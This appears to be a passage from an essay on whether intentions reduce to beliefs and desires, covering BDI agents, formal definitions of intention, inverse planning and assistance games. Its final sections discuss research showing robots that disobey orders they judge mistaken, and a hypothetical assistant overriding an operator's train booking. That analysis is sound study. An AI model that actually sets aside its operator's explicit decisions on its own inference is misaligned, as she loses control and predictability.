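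Reinforcement learning has another device, called an *option*. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined it in 1999 as a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Go to the left goal" could be an option that stops only on arrival. An agent that selects it will walk left after the push without comparing the goals again. However, Sutton and his colleagues also proved that an agent never does worse, and sometimes does better, if it breaks off an option whenever starting another would be worth more. In this example, breaking off would gain the agent 2. Multi-step options can make learning and planning easier, but they don't give an agent a reason to persist if comparing its alternatives takes no time or effort.

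### Rosie the repair robot

Bratman worked on the same problem with two AI researchers. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) granted that maximising expected utility might be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited resources. But the world can change while a real agent is still thinking, so they designed an agent whose plans reduce how much thinking it has to do.

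The agent considers new courses of action either because it needs to fill in a partial plan or because its environment has changed. A *compatibility filter* checks each proposal against the agent's existing plans. The agent weighs the proposals that pass and normally ignores the others. A second mechanism, the *filter override*, makes an exception for certain kinds of problem and opportunity. If an incompatible proposal triggers the override, the agent reconsiders its plan.

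They illustrated this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen, intending to replace the picture tube, and takes a new tube with her.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was that the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, thinking about it cost more than she gained |
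| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, she thought about it for nothing |
| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | Doesn't reconsider | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Doesn't reconsider | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up other work | Doesn't reconsider | Yes |

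No design can get all six cases right. If Rosie could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, she might as well make the change without deliberating. A designer has to settle for an override that works well on the whole. For example, Rosie should usually reconsider when she finds a way to avoid using an expensive tube, but usually not when the choice is between two tubes that are nearly the same.

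In the two-goal example, the designer might set the override to respond only to savings of more than 3. The agent would then ignore the saving of 2 after the push. If the agent were instead pushed four steps to the right, the left goal would be worth 3 and the right goal 9, so it would reconsider.

The robot doesn't maximise expected utility at each step, but the designer can still use expected utility to choose the override that does best on average. Bratman conjectured in 1992 that AI designers might go further and judge the whole architecture by its consequences, though he preferred a more restricted approach to the rationality of human planners.

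### Belief, desire and intention as separate parts

Rosie's design was an early belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) divides the tradition that developed around such designs into Bratman's philosophy, a family of logics, and software. In the software, an agent pursues an intention by selecting a plan and executing it.

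Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave one of the first logical definitions of commitment. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* if it believes that something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of performing it knowingly. An agent with a persistent goal of reaching the left goal would keep going however far anyone pushed it, which seems fanatical. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an agent also drop a persistent goal when some further condition stops holding, such as the condition that the other goal is no more than 3 steps closer.

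Cohen and Levesque define persistent goals in terms of beliefs, goals, and how long the goals last. In this respect their logic is closer to reductionism than to Bratman's view, which inspired it.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated intention as basic. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) represents the future as a branching tree and associates three sets of possible worlds with an agent: those it believes possible, those it desires to bring about, and those it commits itself to achieving. Each step from one set to the next prunes branches from the tree. For the agent on the line, the first set includes futures in which it stands still, the second only those in which it reaches a goal, and the third only those in which it reaches the left goal. Rao and Georgeff also showed how to convert an ordinary decision tree into this form, so that decision theory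 can determine which intentions the agent forms. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later described the three attitudes as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states.

This is a useful way to build software, but a separate symbol for intention is weak evidence that people have a separate mental state, since a modeller could give hope its own set of possible worlds too.

### From policies to intentions and back

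In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) worked out how to translate between BDI agents and Markov decision processes. In their terms, an intention is a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and an *i-plan* is a sequence of actions for reaching that state.

One can easily get an i-plan from a policy by following the policy from the present state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, and writing down the actions until the state's value stops rising. Simari and Parsons prove that if a BDI agent always picks the best intention and the best i-plan, and breaks ties in the same way as the policy, its i-plans will agree with an optimal policy. This assumption is hard to meet because the agent has to pick the best intention before working out how to achieve it. This is why BDI agents often fall short of the optimum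 in practice.

The reverse translation, from an i-plan to a policy, matters more for the question of reduction. Simari and Parsons assign a number to each action in the plan. The *i*-th action gets *i* times the utility of the whole plan, and any action that isn't in the plan gets 0. If the committed agent plans five steps to the left, and the plan has a utility of 1, the steps get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that always takes the action with the highest number will follow the plan. They then use these numbers as rewards to work out what the agent should do if it strays from the path.

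Simari and Parsons derived these "rewards" from the plan, so the rewards don't show what the agent wanted before it made the plan. If the agent changes its intention, they have to derive new ones. They also set aside desires and the original rewards at the start, on the grounds that these matter only for arriving at intentions and policies. So they show that the two kinds of agent can behave alike, which is far from showing that intentions are made of desires.

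The choice between the models also affects how well an agent performs. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons compared them in TileWorld, a simulated environment. The decision-process agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large for it to solve exactly.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

So far the agent's utilities have stayed the same. When they change over time, decision theorists disagree about how much weight an earlier plan should have. The economist Peter Hammond discussed the problem in 1976, and the philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* made three responses to it well known.

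Suppose the woman choosing between a reward of 4 on day 10 and a reward of 8 on day 13 knows that her preference will reverse. On day 0, she can also pay a fee of 1, taken out of the larger reward, to have the smaller one removed.

| Kind of chooser | What she does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait, sees no need to pay, and takes the smaller reward on day 10 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that she won't wait, and pays to remove the temptation | 7 |
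| Resolute | Plans to wait, doesn't pay, and waits | 8 |

The naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. The sophisticated chooser treats her future choices as facts and considers only the plans she expects to follow. The resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later acts on it *because* she adopted it.

McClennen defended resolute choice by rejecting separability, the principle that a person who has reached a certain point in a plan should choose exactly as she would if her life had begun there with the same options. The Bellman equation assumes separability, since V(*s*) depends only on what can happen from *s* onwards. McClennen thought that someone part-way through a plan is in a different position from someone who never had one. A resolute chooser does better than the other two here, and could also win Kavka's million.

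As in the toxin puzzle, doing better overall doesn't show that the later act is rational. If the woman has a strong enough desire to keep to her plan, then keeping to it on day 10 maximises her utility. If she still prefers the smaller reward, keeping to the plan goes against her present preference, which most decision theorists would call a mistake.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to evaluate plans or single actions. AI researchers often compare whole plans by their expected values and cite classical decision theory as justification. Pollock argues in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003) that the classical theory is incompatible with this simple way of comparing plans, so anyone defending the practice must first show that the theory is wrong.

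### Plans that break ties

Van Hees and Roy put intentions into a decision tree. Their agents are perfectly rational, can calculate anything without effort, and never make mistakes. Each agent has a set of intended outcomes and a set of intended actions. Its intentions must be consistent, as Bratman requires, and the intended actions must guarantee the intended outcomes. This last condition means that an agent can intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery. It would also rule out the intention of Sinhababu's basketball player to score. Finally, the agent must not intend a plan if it could have intended one with a higher expected value.

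An agent like this has no use for partial plans, because it can work out in advance what to do in every situation its plan might lead to. Van Hees and Roy conclude that its intentions "reduce to plans of actions". *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* (Roy 2005) makes the same point about game theory, where the concept of a strategy already covers the plans of ideal agents. Roy thinks plans matter more for agents with limited powers, who have to decide which options to consider before they can compare them.

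This reduction differs from the one Davidson's followers and Sinhababu have in mind. A plan of action, in van Hees and Roy's sense, specifies what the agent will do at each choice it reaches. It isn't a combination of beliefs and desires, and beliefs and desires don't always determine it. If the operator ranks the two trains equally, the plan to take the morning train and the plan to take the evening train both maximise expected utility. Van Hees and Roy show that adding her intentions can narrow these down to one. Two operators could have the same probabilities and utilities and still intend to take different trains.

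Van Hees and Roy also found cases in which the usual way of assigning utilities fails. Bratman described two pilots who each drop a bomb that destroys a school. Terror Bomber means to kill the children in order to demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber is aiming at the munitions plant next door and knows that the children will die. If the children had been elsewhere, only Strategic Bomber would still have dropped his bomb. A court might punish Terror Bomber more severely, so the same action can have different consequences depending on the intention behind it. Van Hees and Roy therefore assign utilities to pairs of a plan and the events that result from it. They leave open when a person's preferences can be represented in this way. To handle the toxin puzzle, they also made forming an intention a move in the tree.

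### Three agents that carry on

If utilities can depend on plans, we can easily describe the committed agent on the line as a maximiser. Suppose it gets a bonus of 3 for reaching whichever goal it picked first. After the push, the left goal is worth 5 + 3 = 8 and the right goal is still worth 7, so carrying on maximises its utility.

The state does have to include the agent's initial choice. Suppose two agents are in the same position, but one initially picked the left-hand goal and the other picked the right-hand one. Each should continue toward the goal it picked, but utilities that depended only on position couldn't make it strictly best for one agent to go left and for the other to go right.

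The bonus is only one of several ways to produce this behaviour. A second agent gets no bonus, but working out a new route costs it 3. A third has neither the bonus nor the cost, but has a filter like Rosie's, which blocks any change of plan that would save 3 or less. All three carry on after the push, and all three turn round if a bigger push makes the right goal better by 6. They differ only when someone interferes:

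| Agent | After the push | If someone supplies the new route for free | If someone makes it choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for its first choice | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| Cost of 3 for a new route | Carries on | Turns round | Carries on |
| Filter that blocks savings of up to 3 | Carries on | Carries on | Turns round |

The first agent wants to reach the goal it picked, and the second wants to avoid some trouble. The third is more like someone who treats the question as closed, since it would choose the right goal if it reconsidered. If human intentions work like the filter, it would be a mistake to call them preferences for sticking to a choice, even though that description would often predict behaviour correctly.

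A theorist could still write a utility function for the third agent, by making the value of each goal depend on whether anyone had asked the agent to choose again. A general method is to consider every complete history of what an agent might decide and do, and assign 1 to those in which it does what it would in fact do at every point, and 0 to the rest. Whatever the agent does then maximises its utility. Because this method works for a resolute person, someone who soon breaks every resolution, and a thermostat, being able to represent someone's commitments as preferences doesn't show that they *are* preferences.

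### Could a representation be all a reduction needs?

On the opposing view, this objection requires too much of preferences. We attribute preferences to people to make sense of what they do, not by observing utilities in their heads. If a utility function captures everything a person would do in every situation, there may be no further fact about what she prefers. Cheng and colleagues, who reject this kind of view, describe it as holding that complicated desires need only a complicated reward function, with no additional mental representation. The view fits well with the widely held theory that desires are dispositions to act. A defender can add that needing a more complicated utility function doesn't prove that intention is a separate state in people, any more than a separate component in a BDI program does.

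This position is consistent, but it makes the reduction true almost by definition. Reflexes and habits would also consist of preferences, and no experiment could show that an intention doesn't consist of them.

The committed agent's state also had to include the fact that it had picked the left goal, so the theorist again has to describe picking without mentioning intention. In a simple game, the theorist can record the direction of the agent's first step instead, but when the operator picks a train on Sunday, she takes no step to record.

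A reductionist like Sinhababu would do better to accept a stricter standard, on which a real desire also affects what a person notices and feels. By that standard, the operator who would happily switch trains to save £1 shows no sign of a desire to stick to what she picked, although a theorist could easily write a utility function for her too.

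## Can an intention be computed from probabilities and utilities?

Some computer scientists try to calculate what a person intends from her probabilities and utilities, instead of writing a utility function to fit her commitments. The probabilities represent her beliefs and the utilities her preferences, so a calculation that always gave the right answer would be strong evidence that intention reduces to belief and desire.

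Two detailed attempts are Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Both use a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. A theorist can set one variable by hand, keep the rules for the others, and work out what would change. The basic idea is that someone acts in order to bring about an outcome if she wouldn't need to act that way if the outcome were certain anyway.

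### Watering a plant

Suppose a woman can water a plant or leave it to die. For her, watering itself has a utility of -1 and the plant's survival has a utility of 5. Watering also wets the path, which she is indifferent to.

| What we guarantee | Value of watering | Value of not watering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| The plant survives | 4 | 5 |
| The path gets wet | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

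If the plant were going to survive anyway, she would do better not to water it, so she intends its survival. If the path were going to get wet anyway, she would still water the plant, so she doesn't intend the wet path.

Ward and colleagues give a similar example without the costs or the path. They say informally that Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were sure to grow, but their definition requires only that guaranteeing the outcome would make some alternative "just as good". If watering cost nothing, both options would be worth 5 once the plant was safe, and the woman might water it anyway. She would still count as intending its survival, which seems right.

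The full definition concerns policies, not single actions. It also covers uncertainty about the *setting*, meaning everything that the model leaves to chance, such as the weather. A person who follows a policy π intentionally causes some outcomes *O* in a setting *e* if:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes those in *O*, and for each variable in *Y* there is a set of settings in which we hold it fixed. For the variables in *O*, these settings include *e*. *W* stands for all these sets of settings together.
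2. For some alternative policy π̂ in a chosen reference set, E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[*U* with *Y* fixed in *W*].
3. *Y* and the sets of settings are minimal, so the second condition would fail if we left anything out.

Here E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] is the total utility she can expect from her own policy. The right-hand side is what she could expect from the alternative if the variables in *Y* took the values they would have had under her own policy. In the example, fixing the plant's survival gives 4 ≤ 5, which holds, and fixing the wet path gives 4 ≤ 0, which fails. Fixing both also gives 4 ≤ 5, but the third condition excludes the path because fixing the plant's survival alone is enough.

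Suppose there is an even chance of rain, which would save the plant without her help. Not watering is then worth 2.5, so she still waters. To make not watering worth 5, we only need to guarantee that the plant survives in dry weather. On this definition, she intentionally causes the plant to survive if the weather turns out dry but not if it rains, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases. So the definition covers what people intentionally bring about, not the state of intending. Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states.

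Causal models handle side effects better than many logics of intention. According to *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), people often intend one thing without intending another that they know is equivalent to it. A logic that represents an intention only by the possible worlds in which it succeeds can't allow for this. If the path got wet in exactly the worlds where the plant survived, such a logic would imply that the woman who intends to save the plant also intends to wet the path. A causal model can distinguish the two outcomes because we can intervene in the model to wet the path without saving the plant.

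The result still depends on which variables the theorist includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying has a utility of −1, good grades have a utility of 10, and the job that good grades will bring adds another 10. She seems to intend both the grades and the job, but guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so on their definition she intends only the grades. They can get the right answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, and they accept that intention depends on the model. That dependence is reasonable if the variables reflect distinctions the student herself draws, but her intentions can't depend on how much detail a theorist includes.

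### The same ingredients as Davidson's

The only facts about the person that these definitions use are her actions, her probabilities (including her beliefs about causes) and her utilities. In 1963, Davidson similarly explained acting with an intention in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, and denied that there was any further state.

The theorist also has to choose the reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job would have paid the same but pleased his parents instead. If we compare his choice with taking no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the second job, he intends only to impress her. Both answers are sensible, because the first explains why he took a job at all and the second explains why he took that particular job.

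Davidson also required that the person's reason *cause* the action, which the definitions don't require. His churchgoer James wants to please his mother but goes only to meet a friend. Suppose going itself has a utility of −1, seeing his friend 5 and pleasing his mother 2, so that going has a total utility of 6. If we guarantee that he will see his friend, staying at home has a utility of 5, so he would still go. If we also guarantee that his mother will be pleased, staying at home has a utility of 7, so he would stay. The definitions therefore imply that he intends both, although only seeing his friend is his reason for going. A theorist could leave out the utility of pleasing his mother, but would first have to know that pleasing her wasn't his reason for going.

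Ward and colleagues also have a behavioural definition, which handles this case better. It depends on whether a person actually changes what she does when someone guarantees the outcome. If James stays at home once he is sure to see his friend elsewhere, but still goes to church once his mother is sure to be pleased, he was going to church to see his friend. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that maximises expected utility no matter what anyone changes, and that departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly better result. James isn't such an agent, because one of his desires doesn't influence what he does.

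Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to a system trained to play the video game *CoinRun*, in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the system, it still ran to the end, so by this definition it had not intended to get the coin. In another test, the language model GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But it is hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else that matters, and Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

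Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss Davidson's unnerved climber. They say he didn't let go intentionally because he had no alternative at that moment. This is right, but deciding whether he had an alternative is very close to deciding whether he let go intentionally, so the definition contributes little to the answer.

### Before acting, and between equals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a person as having intended an action if she performed it, could have done something else, and had no alternative with greater expected utility. This definition doesn't apply to actions she hasn't performed yet. Their definition of intending an *outcome* by means of an action can apply before she acts, but only once we specify the action.

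Ties cause a further problem. Suppose Bratman's driver, for whom routes 101 and 280 are equally good, decides on 101 but absent-mindedly takes 280. No alternative was better, so the definition implies that she took 280 intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply, as they do about the climber, that an inattentive driver has no alternative, but that would imply that a driver who took her chosen route while daydreaming didn't take it intentionally either.

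The definitions of intended outcomes do better, but they still don't identify which road the driver has decided on. If her only alternative to 101 is 280, she intends nothing by taking 101, because 280 is just as good even with no outcome guaranteed. If her only alternative is staying at home, she intends to reach San Francisco. This describes her reasons correctly, since she has a reason to go to San Francisco and none to prefer 101. Ward and colleagues think their definition captures commitment because it applies to a whole policy, including future decisions. But they assume that we already know which policy she is following, and her probabilities and utilities don't determine this when two policies are equally good.

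Other definitions don't solve this problem with probabilities and utilities alone. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) calculates an "intention quotient" for a policy, which can be interpreted as a measure of commitment to reaching a certain state, but it doesn't model how agents reconsider over time. *Towards Responsible AI* builds on this work and calls consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem.

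*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) can describe plans for later because it adds a *partial strategy*, which restricts some of what a person will do and leaves the rest open. On Sunday, the operator's partial strategy might be to board the morning train on Wednesday, whatever she does before then. If this gives her a 95 per cent chance of arriving by lunchtime, she plans, with probability 0.95, to arrive by then. The formalism also includes "utilitarian intentions", which lapse if their utility falls below a threshold. It can therefore represent both an intention for the future and a choice between equally good options, but the partial strategy has to be added to the probabilities and utilities, as intentions are in van Hees and Roy's model.

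This shows that a reductionist can't derive every intention from how likely a person thinks things are and how much she wants them. It doesn't refute Sinhababu, because on his account an intention also depends on how a desire and a belief combine, which a list of probabilities and utilities leaves out.

### Working back from what someone does

An assistant usually has to work in the opposite direction, from what its operator does or says to what she is aiming at. The standard method is *inverse planning*. It assumes that people act more or less rationally and asks which goal would best explain what they have done. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal *g* after a series of actions is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of each action given that goal:

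P(*g* | *a*₁, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *g*) × … × P(*a*<sub>T</sub> | *g*)

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a typical rule for how likely each action is:

P(*a* | *g*) = e<sup>−*β*C(*a*, *g*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>−*β*C(*a*′, *g*)</sup>

C(*a*, *g*) is the cost of the best plan for reaching *g* after doing *a*, and the sum covers all the available actions. The number *β* measures how reliably the person takes the cheaper course. If it is 0, she acts at random. (The original rule also lets the observer infer what the person believes.)

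In the earlier example, an agent starts midway between two goals, 4 steps from each, and steps left. The left goal is now 3 steps away, but would have been 5 away if the agent had gone right. With *β* at 1, an agent heading for the left goal would step left with probability e<sup>−3</sup> / (e<sup>−3</sup> + e<sup>−5</sup>), or 88 per cent, and an agent heading for the right goal would do so 12 per cent of the time. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, an observer should now be 88 per cent sure that the agent is heading for the left goal.

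Words can be evidence in the same way. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) models a person with a large goal, such as tidying the bedroom. She picks a part she wants help with, such as getting the books into a box, then chooses a task for the robot, such as handing her a particular book. Finally, she gives an instruction, and the robot reasons back from what she said and did. Similarly, an assistant that reads "book the morning train" could infer that the operator wants to be in another city by Thursday. If the morning train sold out, it could suggest the evening one.

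Assuming that people are roughly rational can mislead an observer, since people act on habit and make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids this assumption by learning from examples of behavior for which researchers already know the rewards. It treats an action as a sign of a person's goals rather than as an attempt to achieve them as well as possible. This works only if people keep behaving in the same kind of way as in the examples.

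### A reward or a plan

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is the problem Gabriel raised. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result that a system can learn enough to imitate someone without identifying her rewards. So a system could predict an operator's behaviour perfectly in familiar circumstances and still be wrong about what she wants.

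A pick between equals is a simple case in which this matters. Suppose the agent then gets the same push as before, which leaves it 5 steps from the left goal and 3 from the right. Three hypotheses about the agent make different predictions, again with *β* at 1:

| Hypothesis about the agent | Chance that it steps left after the push | Chance that it steps left if it starts a new round from the same place |
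|---|---|---|
| It values only the left goal | 88% | 88% |
| It values both equally and heads for the nearer one | 12% | 12% |
| It values both equally but has picked the left one for this round | 88% | 12% |

If the agent steps left both before and after the push, an observer who starts undecided between the first two hypotheses will be 93 per cent sure that it values only the left goal. If the third hypothesis is true, the observer has mistaken a pick for a preference and will make bad predictions in the next round. An assistant could make the same mistake by booking morning trains for an operator who once picked one. A more complicated reward function could include a bonus for finishing what the agent has picked, but the observer would then have to infer the pick as well as the rewards.

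Some recent methods infer more than a reward. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that could explain what someone had been doing, such as "patrol the border". Their system used Bayes' rule to weigh the programs, then ran the most likely ones to predict what the person would do next. It was up to 50 per cent more accurate than rival methods, which included inverse planning and directly imitating behaviour. It predicted what human players would do about as accurately as 25 people did on the same task.

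The researchers had asked the ten human players to act out ten routines, so the data favoured a method that looks for routines. People still predicted better than the system when a player had a goal such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A routine also isn't the same as an intention, because someone can wait for the green light out of habit. Jha and colleagues' results show that it can be useful to infer what someone is disposed to do without first inferring what she wants, but not that the system has found her intentions.

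*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closer to inferring a plan. A robot watches someone do a task one to three times and looks for a program of goals, ordered steps and constraints that would make the demonstration rational. For example, it has to work out that someone is putting utensils into a pot upright and in order of size. It then makes its own plan for a different kitchen. After one demonstration, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that planned without this kind of inference, and after three it was 28 points higher. But those systems didn't infer rewards either, so the comparison doesn't show that inferring plans works better than inferring rewards.

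There is more direct evidence that people infer one another's plans. *Inferring Joint Commitment from Observed Coordination* reports two experiments in which a total of 785 participants watched two farmers harvest berries. They judged the farmers to be more committed to each other if they had cooperated repeatedly, or if each needed the other to avoid a worse result. In Cheng, Zhu and colleagues' *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, people played the restaurant game on the same map as another player. They tended to avoid the restaurant the other player seemed to be heading for, although they had been told they didn't need to. Both restaurants were equally good in the game, so they were presumably responding to the other player's choice, not to a preference.

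## Does intent alignment collapse into preference alignment?

An AI assistant could respect its operator's choices much as players in the restaurant game respected one another's. But if the collapse claim is true, this is no different from satisfying her preferences. The most direct argument for the claim relies on the reduction:

1. An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what its operator intends it to do.
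2. Her intentions consist of her beliefs and desires.
3. To do what those beliefs and desires call for is to satisfy her preferences.
4. So an intent-aligned assistant tries to satisfy her preferences.

The debate over reduction is about premise 2. But the argument fails even if premise 2 is true, because premise 3 is false.

### Gin that is really petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams thought the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

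Suppose the man asks a household robot to mix him a drink from that bottle, and the robot can tell that it contains petrol. On a reductive account, his intention to have a drink from this bottle consists of his desire for a gin and tonic and his belief that the bottle will provide one. But he would much rather have no drink than drink petrol, so serving it would not satisfy his preferences.

A defender of premise 3 may reply that the man's real intention is to have a gin and tonic. He does intend that, but he also intends to use this bottle. If the robot pours gin from another bottle, it carries out the first intention and not the second. That would be sensible, since he intended to use this bottle only as a means to the drink. An intent-aligned robot therefore needn't serve petrol. Still, one of his intentions requires something his preferences don't, which is enough to refute premise 3.

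The defender could also say that the man does prefer mixing this drink to not mixing it, given what he believes. Suppose the man assigns a utility of 5 to a gin and tonic, −100 to petrol and 0 to no drink, and is 99 per cent sure that the bottle contains gin. Given his beliefs, the drink's expected utility is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95. If the robot uses his utilities but its own knowledge that the bottle contains petrol, the drink's utility is −100.

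If preference alignment meant following his present ranking of actions, the robot would serve the petrol, and premise 3 would hold in this case. But few people want preference alignment to work that way. Premise 3 would still fail in the operator's train case, because she ranks the two bookings equally even after she has picked the morning train.

### If intention doesn't reduce

Opponents of reduction can't assume that intent alignment and preference alignment lead to different behaviour either. Even if Bratman is right that intentions are distinct states, an operator could have no false beliefs, always decide on whatever she ranks strictly highest, and change her decision whenever her ranking changes. An assistant that carried out her decisions would then do exactly what a preference-aligned assistant would do.

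| | The two aims lead to the same action | The two aims lead to different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention reduces | He wants gin, and the bottle he asks for contains gin | He wants gin, and the bottle he asks for contains petrol |
| Intention doesn't reduce | She decides on the train she likes better | She picks between equally good trains, and then the other one becomes cheaper |

Two different aims can lead to the same action, so the cases in the middle column only weakly support the collapse claim. Even reductionists can accept the last case, if they can explain what picking is.

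### Orders as evidence

The most developed theory of preference alignment uses *assistance games*, which researchers introduced in the 2010s under names such as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*)

where *s* is the state, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are what the human and the assistant do, and *θ* represents what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward it expects, and learns about *θ* from what she does. An order is one of the things she does. It therefore has no authority of its own, and the assistant follows it only in so far as it is evidence of what would satisfy her.

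*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order at each step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human always gives the best order. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders can do better for her than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

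Milli and colleagues also found that a robot with an incomplete model of its operator's preferences may serve her worse than one that blindly obeys. If she cares about arriving rested but the robot's model includes only price and speed, the robot will take some of her sensible orders for mistakes. They suggested that a robot should obey its first few orders regardless and check how many of them fit its model. If too many don't fit, it should keep obeying. They concluded that designers should for now err on the side of obedience.

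This is an argument for obeying people who know things about themselves that the robot doesn't, but it gives the robot no reason to follow an order that picks between equally good options. One of the theorems assumes that the robot will follow the order when several actions tie for best.

Later work makes orders more effective as evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good next move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot assumes the person acts as if she were alone, it will think she is twice as likely to make a side move if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. After seeing that move, it raises the probability of the first shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.25,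 the new probability is 0.4, so the robot still expects the second shape and builds it. If she wants the first, no move she can make will prevent this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it. It reasons that if she had wanted the second shape, she would have made the move that fits only that shape. This gives her more control over the robot, but only through its belief about what she wants.

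Assistance games used to be too hard to solve except for very small examples. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*, where there were over 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A simulated builder completed 71 per cent of a house in 200 actions when working alone, and 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant's help. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, the assistant removed the rest of the row.

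### A euro off the evening fare

Suppose the operator orders the morning train and then stops answering her phone, and the evening train turns out to be €1 cheaper. Before the order, her assistant thought there was a 25% chance that the morning train was worth €4 more to her, a 25% chance that the evening train was, and a 50% chance that she valued them equally. She would always order the morning train if she valued it more, never if she valued the evening train more, and half the time if she valued them equally. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should now think there is a 50% chance that the morning train is worth €4 more to her and a 50% chance that she values them equally.

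The morning train is therefore worth 0.5 × €4 = €2 more to her on average. That exceeds the €1 she would save, so the assistant keeps to her order. Suppose instead that her message had ended, "I don't mind which, I tossed a coin."

| What the operator said | Expected extra value of the morning train | Saving on the evening train | If the order is only evidence | If the order settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
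| Nothing | €0 | €1 | Evening | No order to follow |
| "Book the morning train" | €2 | €1 | Morning | Morning |
| The same, and that she tossed a coin | €0 | €1 | Evening | Morning |

Once the assistant learns of the coin toss, it knows that her order was no evidence of a preference, but the order still stands. She has decided on the morning train, and a human secretary who booked the evening one would have to explain why.

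Overriding her may have drawbacks that the assistant should count. Her hosts may have arranged to meet the morning train, or she may hate being second-guessed. If avoiding these drawbacks is worth more than €1 to her, the assistant books the morning train after all. The two kinds of assistant then differ only when it is worth less than €1 to her.

A difference this small hardly matters for one ticket, but an operator gives her assistant many orders. If it treats them all as evidence of her preferences, she can predict what it will do only by predicting its estimates of those preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that, in its version of the game, the human always does best to report her preferences honestly. In the train case, honesty does save her €1, but if she wants her decision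 to stand, she would do better not to mention the coin.

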